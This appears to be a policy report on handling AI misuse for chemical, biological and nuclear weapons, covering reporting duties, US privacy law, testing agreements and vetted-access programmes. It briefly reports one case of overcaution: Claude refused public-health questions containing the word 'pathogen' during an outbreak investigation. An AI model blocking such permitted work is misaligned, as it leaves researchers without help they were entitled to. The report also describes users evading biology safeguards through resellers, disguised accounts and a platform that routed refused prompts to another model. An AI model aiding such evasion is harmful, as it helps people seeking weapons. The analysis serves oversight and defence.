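The example uses an error rate per user, but classifiers usually check messages or conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of conversations, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag nearly one in ten innocent people who had 100 conversations each. A company that advertises a low error rate should say whether the rate is per message, per conversation or per user.

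OpenAI's practice seems closer to the narrow version. If it sent the police everything its classifiers flagged, it would surely make far more than the 200 or so referrals it reported for one quarter.

### What a weapons duty should require

Companies should have to report when trained staff have reviewed a case and have reason to believe that a user is trying to make, obtain or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon to hurt people. A company could nearly always claim to be unsure if the law required actual knowledge of the user's intentions. If suspicion were enough, companies would probably report whenever they were in doubt, as banks do.

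This test would cover the user who mentioned killing his parents and asked ChatGPT about a lethal toxin, if reviewers took him seriously. He would count even though he intended only two victims, because he was seeking a prohibited kind of weapon. The test would not cover the scientists whom Anthropic found using disguised accounts, because their intentions are unknown. The company could still warn the government voluntarily, as it did.

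In the United States, the FBI is the natural recipient of these reports because it investigates crimes involving weapons of mass destruction and has a coordinator for them in every field office. Local police officers and most staff at the state offices that receive incident reports would struggle to tell a virology student from a threat.

Reporting users abroad is harder. O'Leary promised direct points of contact with Canadian law enforcement, and OpenAI is now in direct contact with the RCMP's cybercrime centre. Similar arrangements could work with other countries that have independent courts. But some governments might use a report to persecute a dissident or an inconvenient scientist. A company should report users in those countries to its own government, which can decide what to pass on.

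A company should call the authorities at once if an attack seems close. For slower projects, a deadline of 72 hours from the reviewers' decision would leave time to prepare a useful report. The 30 days that banks get would be too long, since a user might finish gathering materials in that time. The law would also need to limit how long a flagged case can wait for review, or a company could avoid the deadline by never reaching a decision.

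US banks may not tell a customer that they have reported him, because he might destroy evidence or disappear. For the same reason, an AI company should not at first tell a user that it has reported him for seeking help with weapons. But the company usually bans the user, which gives him a strong hint that he has been reported. Police should be able to ask a company to delay a ban briefly, as long as the model gives the user no dangerous help in the meantime.

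Keeping reports secret permanently would be unfair to users whom companies report by mistake. OpenAI lets users appeal bans, but users cannot appeal a report they do not know about. The law could require the company to notify the user after a fixed period, perhaps six months, unless a judge agrees that notice would harm an investigation.

Keeping a reported conversation for one year, as with child abuse material, seems long enough, with extensions if the police open a case. When a company dismisses an alert, it should delete the review file much sooner, since the file may contain a novelist's plot or a patient's medical worries. A duty to preserve reported conversations would not help with services that keep no logs.

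A safe harbour should protect companies that report in good faith, as well as those that review a case properly, record their reasons and decide not to report. If the law protected only companies that report, a company's safest course would be to report everyone. A company that ignores an obvious case should have no protection.

### The main objections

**A reporting duty could deter legitimate research.** A microbiologist might avoid asking a useful question if she feared being reported to the police. AI safeguards have already obstructed some public-health work. Claude refused questions containing the word "pathogen" while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was tracing an outbreak on a cruise ship, according to Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026).

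In that example, a filter blocked a word. A reporting duty based on evidence of intent would not apply to the scientists' questions. Researchers might still be afraid because they cannot see how reviewers decide. Companies could reduce that fear by publishing their criteria and the number of people they report, much as the Canadian bill would require. The risk of deterring some research would remain, and no one seems to have measured it for chatbots.

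**Reports could overwhelm the police.** Bruno expects this if companies must report every disturbing conversation, and experience with child abuse material supports him. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Stanford Internet Observatory, 2024) found that officers struggled to pick out the most urgent reports from the huge number they received. A duty limited to CBRN weapons and to cases that staff have reviewed should produce far fewer reports. If it produced thousands a year, the government would have good reason to narrow the duty.

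Even an accurate report helps only if someone acts on it. In the case behind the California ruling on therapists, the therapist warned the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and let him go. He later killed the woman he had threatened. A duty to report users who seek help with weapons would need money for investigators as well as rules for companies.

**A reporting duty could lead companies to monitor their users more, or less.** Geist's worry about surveillance would be strongest if the law required companies to search every conversation, which could also raise constitutional problems. The duty to report child abuse material avoids this by requiring services to report what they find without requiring them to search for it. But, like a duty to report incidents, it gives companies a reason to look less. The law could instead require developers of the most capable models to carry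 out the safety monitoring they already promise in their published frameworks, without adding a general duty to read conversations.

**Users might move to other tools.** A ChatGPT user who knows that OpenAI can report him may switch to an open-weight model on his own computer. Trained people are the most likely to do this and the hardest to catch under a narrow reporting trigger. But careful users already have a reason to leave, because companies monitor conversations and can call the police voluntarily.

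The *Wall Street Journal*'s examples suggest that many users are not careful. The Tumbler Ridge shooter opened a second account with the company that had banned her. If a company reports a user and he moves to another tool, the police still know his name, which they would not if the company had only banned him.

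## What misuse data can governments obtain?

In the United States, police can get a suspect's chatbot conversations with a warrant, or if the company decides that someone's life is in danger. Officials who want to know how people in general try to misuse a model have no comparable power. They depend mostly on what developers choose to tell them and on tests of the model's capabilities, which don't show what users ask for.

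Misuse data comes in four kinds:

- content tied to a named user, meaning the prompts and the model's answers;
- account metadata, such as names, payment details, login times and network addresses;
- anonymised examples, which are conversations without the user's identity;
- aggregate statistics, such as the number of weapons-related requests a filter blocked in a month.

Detectives need names and conversations, while officials checking whether biology filters work can usually rely on examples and counts. The table shows how companies could disclose each kind of data under US law, assuming that the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, which is disputed.

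| Data | Company volunteers it to the government | Government demands it | Government testing agreement | Sharing among companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content tied to a named user | Mainly in emergencies | Warrant | Not needed for testing | Mostly unlawful |
| Account metadata | Mainly in emergencies | Subpoena for basic details; court order for the rest | Not needed for testing | Lawful under the Act |
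| Anonymised examples | Uncertain, because the text is still content | Warrant, probably | Possible if staff rewrite them | Possible if staff rewrite them |
| Aggregate statistics | Lawful | Depends on the regulator's powers | Possible | Lawful |

### Emergencies, subpoenas and warrants

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits both what a service provider may volunteer about its customers and what the government may demand.

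In weapons cases, a provider would mainly rely on the Act's exception for emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. In the U.S. Code (2010), this exception covers the content of messages, and a similar one covers account records. *Closing the Reporting Gap* points out that neither exception requires the provider to disclose anything.

The danger once had to be "immediate", but Congress dropped that word for content in 2002 and for records in 2006, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. A company could therefore argue that a user who is months from finishing a weapon already presents an emergency, particularly if he might disappear before the police get a warrant. The argument is weaker if investigators have plenty of time to get one.

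Another exception lets a provider give the police content that it obtained inadvertently and that appears to concern a crime. This exception fits AI companies badly because a classifier designed to find weapons requests does not find them inadvertently.

The government must meet a higher legal standard to obtain more sensitive data. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, session times, network address and means of payment. Investigators need a court order for other account records, based on specific facts showing that the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. They generally need a warrant based on probable cause to obtain content. They can also require a company to preserve the data it has for 90 days, renewable for another 90, while they apply for access.

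The Act's text still contains exceptions to the warrant rule, for instance for messages more than 180 days old. In *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, Pell and Salgado (2026) propose a single warrant requirement for all content. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) already requires US authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent to get what a user wrote. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has a looser policy that also mentions subpoenas and court orders.

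A safety regulator would have more difficulty getting this data than the police, because search warrants are normally for criminal investigations. A state office that receives incident reports could not ordinarily get a warrant to find out how a biology filter failed. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* argues that the Act probably bars parties to civil lawsuits from subpoenaing chats from AI providers, and by the same reasoning the Act would obstruct many civil regulators.

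Foreign police generally take longer to obtain data. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary serves users in the European Economic Area and requires an order under Irish law, so a German prosecutor would have to go through the Irish authorities. Foreign agencies can also use the emergency exception in OpenAI's policy.

### How often governments ask

Developers publish counts of government requests. The figures below come from OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* (each edition covers six months), OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page and Anthropic's *Government Requests Report*. Where the company reports it, the number of requests that led to a disclosure is in brackets.

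| Company and period | Requests for account data | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43) | 13 (10) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146) | 75 (62) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7) | 2 (2) | 0 (0) |

Government requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026, but they remain few for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Governments made about 73 such requests a quarter in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI made 200 or more referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Although the periods differ, OpenAI seems to refer cases to law enforcement more often than governments ask it for content.

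Police can request a user's account data only once they have some reason to suspect that user. In a weapons case, the chatbot company may be the only one with such a reason, for example when someone is quietly learning to grow a virus.

None of these reports gives the number of requests that concerned weapons. The table also leaves out national-security demands, which companies are allowed to publish only as ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in 2024. These ranges are too wide to show whether intelligence agencies made no demands or sought more content than all the police forces combined.

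### Does the Act cover chatbots?

The Act protects communications held by electronic communication services, such as email providers, and by remote computing services, which store or process data for customers. Congress defined both terms long before companies offered AI chatbots.

In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act covers chatbots. She writes that courts have treated exchanges between a person's browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, although only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries as content. By this reasoning, prompts and answers are content too. She adds that a Homeland Security agent cited the Act in his application for a ChatGPT user's data, although he may have reused a template.

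AI companies may fall outside the Act because of how they use conversations. The Act's warrant rule for remote computing services applies only if the provider may access content solely for storage or processing. In 2024 the California Court of Appeal held that the Act did not cover Snap and Meta because they can access and use customers' information for their own business. Many AI companies train models on users' chats, so a court that followed this ruling could well exclude them too.

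The digital-rights group EFF says the ruling dangerously weakens one of the few federal privacy laws, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Snap Inc. v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2025) lists the case as pending before the California Supreme Court. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers at a privacy conference thought the law probably covers many chatbots but conceded that its outdated definitions could persuade a court otherwise.

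If the Act does not apply, it does not stop a company from volunteering a suspicious conversation to the government when there is no emergency. Only the company's own promises, other privacy laws and fear of losing customers would limit such disclosures. The police could also try to get conversations with a subpoena, unless the Constitution requires a warrant. Congress could settle whether the Act applies in one sentence, and any law on weapons reporting would be a good place for it, since companies cannot sensibly design a reporting system without knowing which disclosures are legal.

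### What the Constitution protects

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government. For decades, it gave little protection to records held by a business, because the Supreme Court reasoned that people who give information to a third party accept the risk that it will reach the government. A bank customer, for example, had no constitutional claim over the bank's records of his account.

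The Court has since narrowed this "third-party doctrine". On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it held by six votes to three that police conduct a search when they obtain a person's phone-location records from a company, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). Justice Elena Kagan wrote that users do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

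*Chatrie* did not concern chatbots, and shortly before the ruling, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chat histories. Chats can reveal more than location records do, including medical fears and private beliefs, which favours protection. But users deliberately send their questions to a company, whereas phones report location largely automatically, and this counts against protection. AI companies' terms of service may weaken the privacy claim further. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* notes that some terms give companies broad discretion to disclose chats, and that email has stronger protection.

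*Chatrie* also began with a "reverse" warrant, which police use when they know the crime but not the suspect. In that case, police asked Google which phones had been near a robbery. Federal investigators have tried something similar with ChatGPT. In 2025, a suspect in a child-exploitation case told an undercover agent about two of his prompts, one of which asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met a *Star Trek* character. The agent got a warrant ordering OpenAI to identify the person who had typed them.

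That prompt was unusual enough to point to one man, but a warrant for everyone who asked about a particular toxin would also return data on toxicologists, students, crime writers and worried parents. The limits on such warrants remain unclear because the Supreme Court sent *Chatrie* back to the lower court to decide whether the location warrant was reasonable, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026). OpenAI's policy requires a request to identify the account "unambiguously", which would exclude a broad search by topic if the company held to it. Pfefferkorn writes that after Google began complying with location warrants, they grew to more than a quarter of all the US warrants it received, which suggests that complying with the first few topic warrants could lead to many more.

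### Reporting what is found and being made to search

A private company can read its customers' messages without violating the Fourth Amendment, which restrains only the government and its agents. If a statute ordered every developer to scan conversations for signs of weapons, a defendant could argue that the company had searched him on the government's behalf, without a warrant or any reason to suspect him. If a court agreed, it could exclude the conversation from his trial, along with any evidence police found because of it, and the statute would have made him harder to convict even if he really was building a weapon.

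The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). It treated private railways' drug and alcohol tests on staff as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged others. It still upheld the tests because their purpose was to prevent accidents. Supporters of compulsory scanning could similarly argue that its purpose is to prevent mass-casualty attacks. That argument would be weaker if the law sent the results straight to the police, because the Court has been much less willing to allow warrantless searches meant to produce evidence of crime.

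Two appeals-court cases about child sexual abuse images show what can go wrong even when a company searches voluntarily. In *United States v. Ackerman* (Gorsuch, 2016), AOL's software had matched one of four images attached to an email to a known illegal image. AOL sent the email to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as the law requires, and an analyst there opened it and viewed all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that the centre counted as part of the government, although it is a private non-profit. Congress had given it duties and powers that no other private body has, and federal money made up as much as three quarters of its budget. The centre had also gone further than AOL by opening the email.

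Despite the ruling, the trial court later refused to exclude the evidence against Walter Ackerman, partly because he could not reasonably expect privacy in the email after AOL had closed his account, according to Midpage's *United States v. Ackerman*. A chatbot user whose account was banned might face the same argument.

Justia's *United States v. Wilson* (2021) describes a case in which Google's software flagged images attached to a man's emails. A police officer viewed the images without a warrant, although nobody at Google or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children had opened them. Under the "private search" rule, the government may repeat a search that a private party has already made but may not go beyond it. The appeals court vacated the conviction because the officer had learned something new by viewing images that no one at Google had seen. Other appeals courts have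 read the rule differently, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021). In a 2024 New York case, described in Hall Approved's *United States v. Maher*, the court held that an automated match may give the police grounds for a warrant but does not replace one.

In those cases, a match meant the file was almost certainly identical to one a person had already seen. When a classifier flags a conversation about viruses, the result is far less certain, and nobody has read the text. AI companies therefore have a legal as well as a practical reason to have staff read a conversation before reporting it, and they should send only the passages staff have read. If the FBI wants the rest of the account's history, it should get a warrant, which the reported passages may well justify.

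According to Pfefferkorn, constitutional limits are also why the law requires companies to report the child abuse material they find but not to search for it. Many companies search anyway. OpenAI made 126,597 reports to the national centre in the first half of 2026.

Rules that hold AI developers to their own safety promises, as California's do, fall between these two positions. If a developer had promised to monitor users, a defendant could argue that the state had compelled the monitoring. Prosecutors would reply that the company chose what to promise and monitored users to stop the model from giving dangerous answers. No court appears to have decided the point. The prosecutors' argument would be stronger if the law required monitoring only to block dangerous answers and fix filters, and put the duty to report users in a separate provision.

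### What testing agreements and industry sharing reveal

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. Its predecessor signed the first agreements in August 2024, which gave it access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's major models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute does similar work. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two bodies versions of their models with some safeguards removed, and information about how the safeguards work, so that testers can look for ways to bypass them.

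This testing produces evidence about capabilities and weak filters, but little about what real users attempt, because the testers write their own prompts. An institute could find that a biology filter fails against one clever wording without knowing whether anyone outside the institute has ever used it. Developers could fill this gap with regular statistics and with realistic prompts that staff have rewritten from actual cases. Staff would have to rewrite them carefully, because a conversation with the name removed is still content under the Stored Communications Act, and a question about an unpublished experiment could identify the only laboratory doing it.

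Companies also share information with one another. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Governments get this information only if a member or the Forum shares it with them, and developers outside the Forum may get none of it.

Sharing of this kind could have helped against the platform that took prompts Claude had refused and sent them to a competitor's model. The competitor would mainly have needed payment details, network addresses and a description of how the platform worked. The Stored Communications Act bars providers from sharing content with other companies in most cases, but lets them give account records to anyone outside the government. A provider can therefore share the information most useful for catching an evasive customer more easily with a rival than with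 the FBI.

### When the government knows more than the company

For nuclear weapons, it was the developer that lacked information. Much of the detailed knowledge is classified, so a company's staff cannot lawfully check whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier developed with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Government specialists supplied indicators for distinguishing worrying conversations from ordinary ones about reactors, medicine or history. Anthropic used these to build the classifier, tested it on artificial conversations and then ran it on some of Claude's traffic.

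Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. That figure does not show how many physics students it flags in normal use, where nearly every question about fission is innocent. Still, the government helped the company improve its safeguards without receiving anyone's conversations or sharing a weapon design.

This approach is harder to apply to biology. The knowledge needed for nuclear weapons is held largely in a few government laboratories, but much of the knowledge relevant to pathogens is in journals and university departments, mixed with the knowledge needed for vaccines. Officials could still share what they have, such as intelligence on how past weapons programmes bought supplies or disguised their work. Anthropic's investigators had to guess what the scientists they found were trying to do, and officials with security clearances might have known more.

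### A secure clearing house

Several proposals would each create a single body to receive and distribute information about AI misuse. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, for example, suggested a central coordinator for dangerous capabilities. For threats by individual users, *Closing the Reporting Gap* proposes a tipline where experts would screen whatever companies' algorithms flagged as seriously threatening.

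Moving that judgement to outside experts would relieve companies of hard decisions, but it raises a legal problem under *Ackerman* and *Wilson*. A tipline that Congress created, funded and gave special powers could count as part of the government, and its experts could be conducting unlawful searches if they opened conversations that no company employee had read. The experts would also receive every false alarm. Trained company staff should read each case before it leaves the company, and the outside experts should advise on the difficult ones.

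A clearing house would work better if it handled mostly technical information: how someone got past a filter, which kinds of model are vulnerable, a rewritten example, and counts of similar attempts. Reports that name users should go directly to the FBI through a separate channel. This separation would let more people, including smaller developers, see the technical warnings without showing them a list of suspects.

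The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a partial precedent in American law. It protects companies from lawsuits when they share "cyber threat indicators" under its rules, exempts that sharing from antitrust law, and requires them to remove personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. A trick that defeats a model's safeguards might count as an indicator, but a pattern of suspicious virology questions probably would not. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 before temporarily reviving it, so a system for weapons threats should have its own, more durable legal basis.

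Antitrust protection matters because the members would be competitors. Exchanging a description of a flaw is unlikely to harm competition. An agreement to refuse the same customers is more dangerous, because it could amount to a boycott and one company's mistake could cut a researcher off from every leading model. The exemption should cover exchanging warnings, and each company should have to decide for itself whom to ban and hear any appeal.

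A safe harbour should likewise protect a company for sharing information, but not for the conduct that the information reveals. If a developer ignored a broken filter for six months, telling the clearing house about it should not stop an injured person from suing over the delay. Companies will object that their warnings could become evidence against them. Barring the warning itself from court, but allowing other evidence of the same facts, would meet much of that objection.

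A central file of methods that get past biology filters would be worth stealing. The clearing house should therefore keep the dangerous details only until the affected companies have fixed the problem, and omit those details from the warning it sends to most members.

### The civil-liberties case

People tell chatbots things they would not tell the police, and almost none of those things involve weapons. Once a government has easy access to those conversations, officials will be tempted to use it to investigate other crimes, enforce immigration law, or monitor protesters. For example, if Congress authorized access to investigate nerve agents, officials could end up using it to collect evidence of drug purchases.

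Companies also see very little of a user's life. CIGI's *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* notes that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, police knew of the attacker's mental-health crises and of guns in her home, while OpenAI had only her chats. The essay concludes that a legal duty to report would push companies to over-report. But the same facts also favour some reporting, since police could have combined the chats with what they already knew. The essay's argument is strongest against sending police unreviewed material or letting them treat a company's report as proof.

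Storing conversations creates a further danger. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, opposed a court order in a copyright case that would have made OpenAI preserve hundreds of millions of users' conversations, and it considers broad retention too risky even for fighting crime. Requiring companies to keep every chat in case one later proved relevant to a weapon would expose far more people to leaks and government scrutiny than ordering them to preserve one suspect's account for 90 days.

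Three limits would address much of this. The first, a purpose restriction, should let officials use reported conversations only to prevent or prosecute CBRN offences, or to stop another imminent threat to life. The 2015 cyber law's list of permitted uses includes responding to a specific threat to use a weapon of mass destruction, but it also covers several ordinary crimes. A weapons law should permit fewer uses.

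Agencies should also delete what they do not need. For a report that has not led to an investigation, a reasonable limit would be 90 days with one renewal, the period the Stored Communications Act already allows for preserving evidence. Officials will sometimes want to keep old reports in case a pattern emerges, but they could instead keep statistics and rewritten examples that do not name suspects.

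An independent auditor should check whether officials obey the rules. The Attorney General must already tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department received data from through voluntary emergency disclosures, and summarise the basis for disclosures of content in cases that closed without charges. That requirement does not cover state and local police, and the department reports on its own conduct. An inspector general with access to the files could sample reports about innocent people and find out what happened to them.

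Audits can find abuse but do little for the person who suffered it. The Stored Communications Act has no rule that keeps improperly obtained conversations out of court, and Pell and Salgado propose adding one. In a weapons-reporting law, such a rule would occasionally help a guilty defendant, but it would also give investigators a reason to get a warrant, which should rarely be difficult in a real weapons case.

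## Should access to a model depend on who the customer is?

AI companies should verify who a customer is before lifting a model's biology safeguards for them, but not before letting someone use an ordinary chatbot. User reports and warrants matter only after someone has used a model, while a know-your-customer (KYC) rule applies before the company provides the service. Banks developed the practice. The US government has adapted it for companies that rent large amounts of computing power, and AI companies for scientists who want fewer restrictions on a finished model.

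### What each check can prove

KYC checks range from a glance at a payment card to months of supervision.

| Check | What it establishes | How a dangerous customer could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details | Someone can pay | Use another person's card, or buy from a reseller |
| Identity documents | A named person exists | Borrow or forge a document, or recruit a helper |
| Institutional affiliation | The person works for a real organisation | Work for a real laboratory and misuse its access |
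| Stated purpose | The project suits the organisation | Describe only the project's beneficial side |
| Continuing review | The use still matches the description | Split the work between accounts, or use a service that keeps no logs |

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to open a new account, though it does not show what anyone intends to do with the model. It also helps the police identify a user whom the company later reports.

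A scientist affiliated with an institution has a plausible reason to ask about viruses, and has colleagues who might notice misconduct. Affiliation also suggests that the scientist has access to a laboratory and the practical skill to use it, which a chatbot cannot supply. The people who most easily pass a check of affiliation are therefore among those who could do the most harm with a model's help.

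### Customers who rent computing power

Training a frontier model takes so many specialised chips that most developers rent them from cloud companies. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed requiring cloud companies to verify their customers. At the time, US cloud companies had no duty to do this before renting out advanced chips, and a Chinese company that could not legally buy the chips could use them over the internet.

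The scheme would apply to customers who use more than a set number of computing operations, which a cloud company can work out from the chip-hours it bills. Cloud companies would have to collect information on these customers, look for fraud, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. They could also cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

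Egan and Heim wanted their scheme to catch foreign militaries evading export controls and to alert the government to any developer, American or foreign, whose next model might have dangerous abilities, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The scheme excludes the computing power used to run finished models, so it would not detect someone asking an existing chatbot about a pathogen.

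The Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule on 29 January 2024. It would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers and tell the government when one of those customers trained a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (2024). It would also have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict customers from certain countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

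The proposal was aimed at foreign hackers and did not cover American customers. According to Mayer Brown (2024), it grew out of a 2021 executive order, which led to a request for comments that September but no rule. President Biden's order on AI, since revoked, added the reports on AI training in October 2023. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an AI policy database, still described the rule as unfinished, based on a copy from March 2025.

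In January 2026 the government made some licences to export chips to China conditional on the buyer using "rigorous" know-your-customer (KYC) procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register (2026)).

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Commerce Department rule in force since 19 November, goes much further. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A "large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of the chips' combined maximum speed. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA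 (2026), citing TechCrunch.

To show they did not know of a forbidden use, suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and changes of use after delivery, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre refuses to provide this information, the rule presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

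The threshold is low compared with the computing power needed to train a frontier model. If each of the 750 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate, they would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and about ten years to reach the 10^26 in the US state laws.

The November rule is meant to stop companies in China and similar countries from renting chips that they are not allowed to buy. The Bureau says that models running on such chips could be used to make weapons of mass destruction more effective, but the check covers the customer's ownership and not its knowledge of biology. The rule could hinder a state weapons programme that wanted to train its own model. It would do little against a terrorist or a lone scientist, who can use a model that someone else has trained.

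The rule may also be open to legal challenge. The Bureau had previously advised that the export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity. It had also supported a bill to expand its powers, apparently because it thought it needed one, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now claims that the ban on renting chips to Chinese companies in this way dates from 2023 (National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026)). The Bureau's claims about past arrangements are contestable, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

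### Programmes for vetted biologists

Checks on people who use finished models are more relevant to the misuse that OpenAI and Anthropic have found. As Anthropic argued when it launched Claude Fable 5, the same question can be beneficial when a biologist asks it and dangerous when someone else does. A filter that checks only the question has to allow it for both people or block it for both. Trusted access lets a company treat them differently.

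OpenAI has more than one such programme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers select institutions a less restricted version of its services, and acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause researchers "high friction". Other vetted organisations can apply to use OpenAI's mainline models for biology. GPT-Rosalind, its most capable life sciences model, has a separate application. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected business customers working to improve human health, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026).

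Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. According to its system card for version 5.1 (Anthropic, 2026), anyone can use Claude Fable, which has strict biology safeguards, but only vetted individuals and organisations can use Claude Mythos, which has looser ones. Safety classifiers still run on Mythos, but with a different threshold, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), a guide by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. The guide notes that Anthropic has described its vetting only in general terms.

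Anthropic set up the biology programme with the US government (Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*). In September 2026 it was open by invitation only. Life scientists can now apply through the Life Sciences Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### One application, step by step

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* shows what a company can ask of a customer, such as a university laboratory that wants help developing a vaccine.

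1. A member of the laboratory gives their identity and affiliation, shows that they have authority to apply, and describes the research. Its purpose must fit the university's mission.
2. OpenAI reviews the application and can request more documents. For GPT-Rosalind, the applicant also has to pass a government ID check and provide basic business information, according to OpenAI's *Request access*.
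3. The university confirms that it has ways to report misconduct and controls against insiders, such as regular reviews of who has access and, where appropriate, background checks. It also names someone to oversee use of the programme.
4. The university accepts terms that allow only the research in its approved application. Vaccine development is one of the uses that OpenAI lists as acceptable.
5. While it has access, the university must tell OpenAI about any material change to the information in its application. It has 24 hours to report suspected misuse or unauthorised access.
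6. OpenAI can ask for further assurances at any time, or suspend or end access without a refund. The decision is at its sole discretion, and the terms do not mention an appeal.

OpenAI checks the applicant and the organisation but relies heavily on the university to supervise everyone else who uses the account. If someone misuses the university's access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim, the university must cover OpenAI's costs. That gives the university a reason to supervise carefully, though its lawyers might instead advise it not to join.

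### Would these checks have caught Anthropic's scientists?

Anthropic's five biological cases are a hard test for trusted access, because the users were researchers and much of their work looked legitimate. An identity check might have caught the users who hid their location, but only because of where they were.

Checking affiliation and purpose would probably not have been enough either. The stated goal of the venom catalogue was to develop medicines, which OpenAI's list of acceptable uses would cover. The grant application drafted through a reseller aimed to weaken a virus. A reviewer reading a short application could easily have approved both. A proposal from a military institute to make a virus more transmissible would have been easier to reject, if the applicant had described it honestly.

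Continuing review has a better chance of catching problems because some warning signs appeared only during the work. These included the request to keep toxins' identities vague and the edited results that presented changes to a virus as losses of function. A biologist who compared either exchange with an approved project description would have had good reason to ask questions.

Trusted access also increases the harm that a mistaken approval could cause. Classifiers had confined the researcher studying an animal virus to two of Anthropic's weakest models. If Anthropic had vetted and approved him, he could have used its strongest model for the same experiments. A company should therefore approve a particular project and have a biologist review a sample of the conversations. Approving a scientist once, for any biological question, would give too much weight to affiliation. GovAI advises developers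 to evaluate the risks of trusted access separately, which makes sense for the same reason.

### Insiders, stolen accounts and missing logs

Some dangerous people hold the jobs that would qualify them for access under a vetting programme. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from, but if the FBI was right, the sender would have passed almost any test of identity, affiliation or purpose.

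OpenAI's requirements for insider controls are a sensible protection against a rogue employee. They fail if the institution itself is pursuing a weapons project, because the person it names to oversee access may be running that project. Staff may not know enough to report it, as was true of many scientists in the Soviet programme Biopreparat. Checks on an institution's ownership and funding, like those in the November chip rule, could help in such cases.

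A thief would want a vetted scientist's account more than an ordinary one. Organisations that use GPT-Rosalind must give access only to people with an approved need, remove it promptly and protect accounts against compromise. The 24-hour deadline for reporting a theft helps only if the customer notices it. Developers could also ask users to confirm their identity again after a sudden change in location, working hours or subject.

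Resellers, like the one in Anthropic's cases, cause a similar problem because the developer knows who holds the account but not who is using the model. The November chip rule addresses this problem for chips by making suppliers look at the data centre's customers. AI developers could likewise refuse to lift biology safeguards for any business that won't identify its users.

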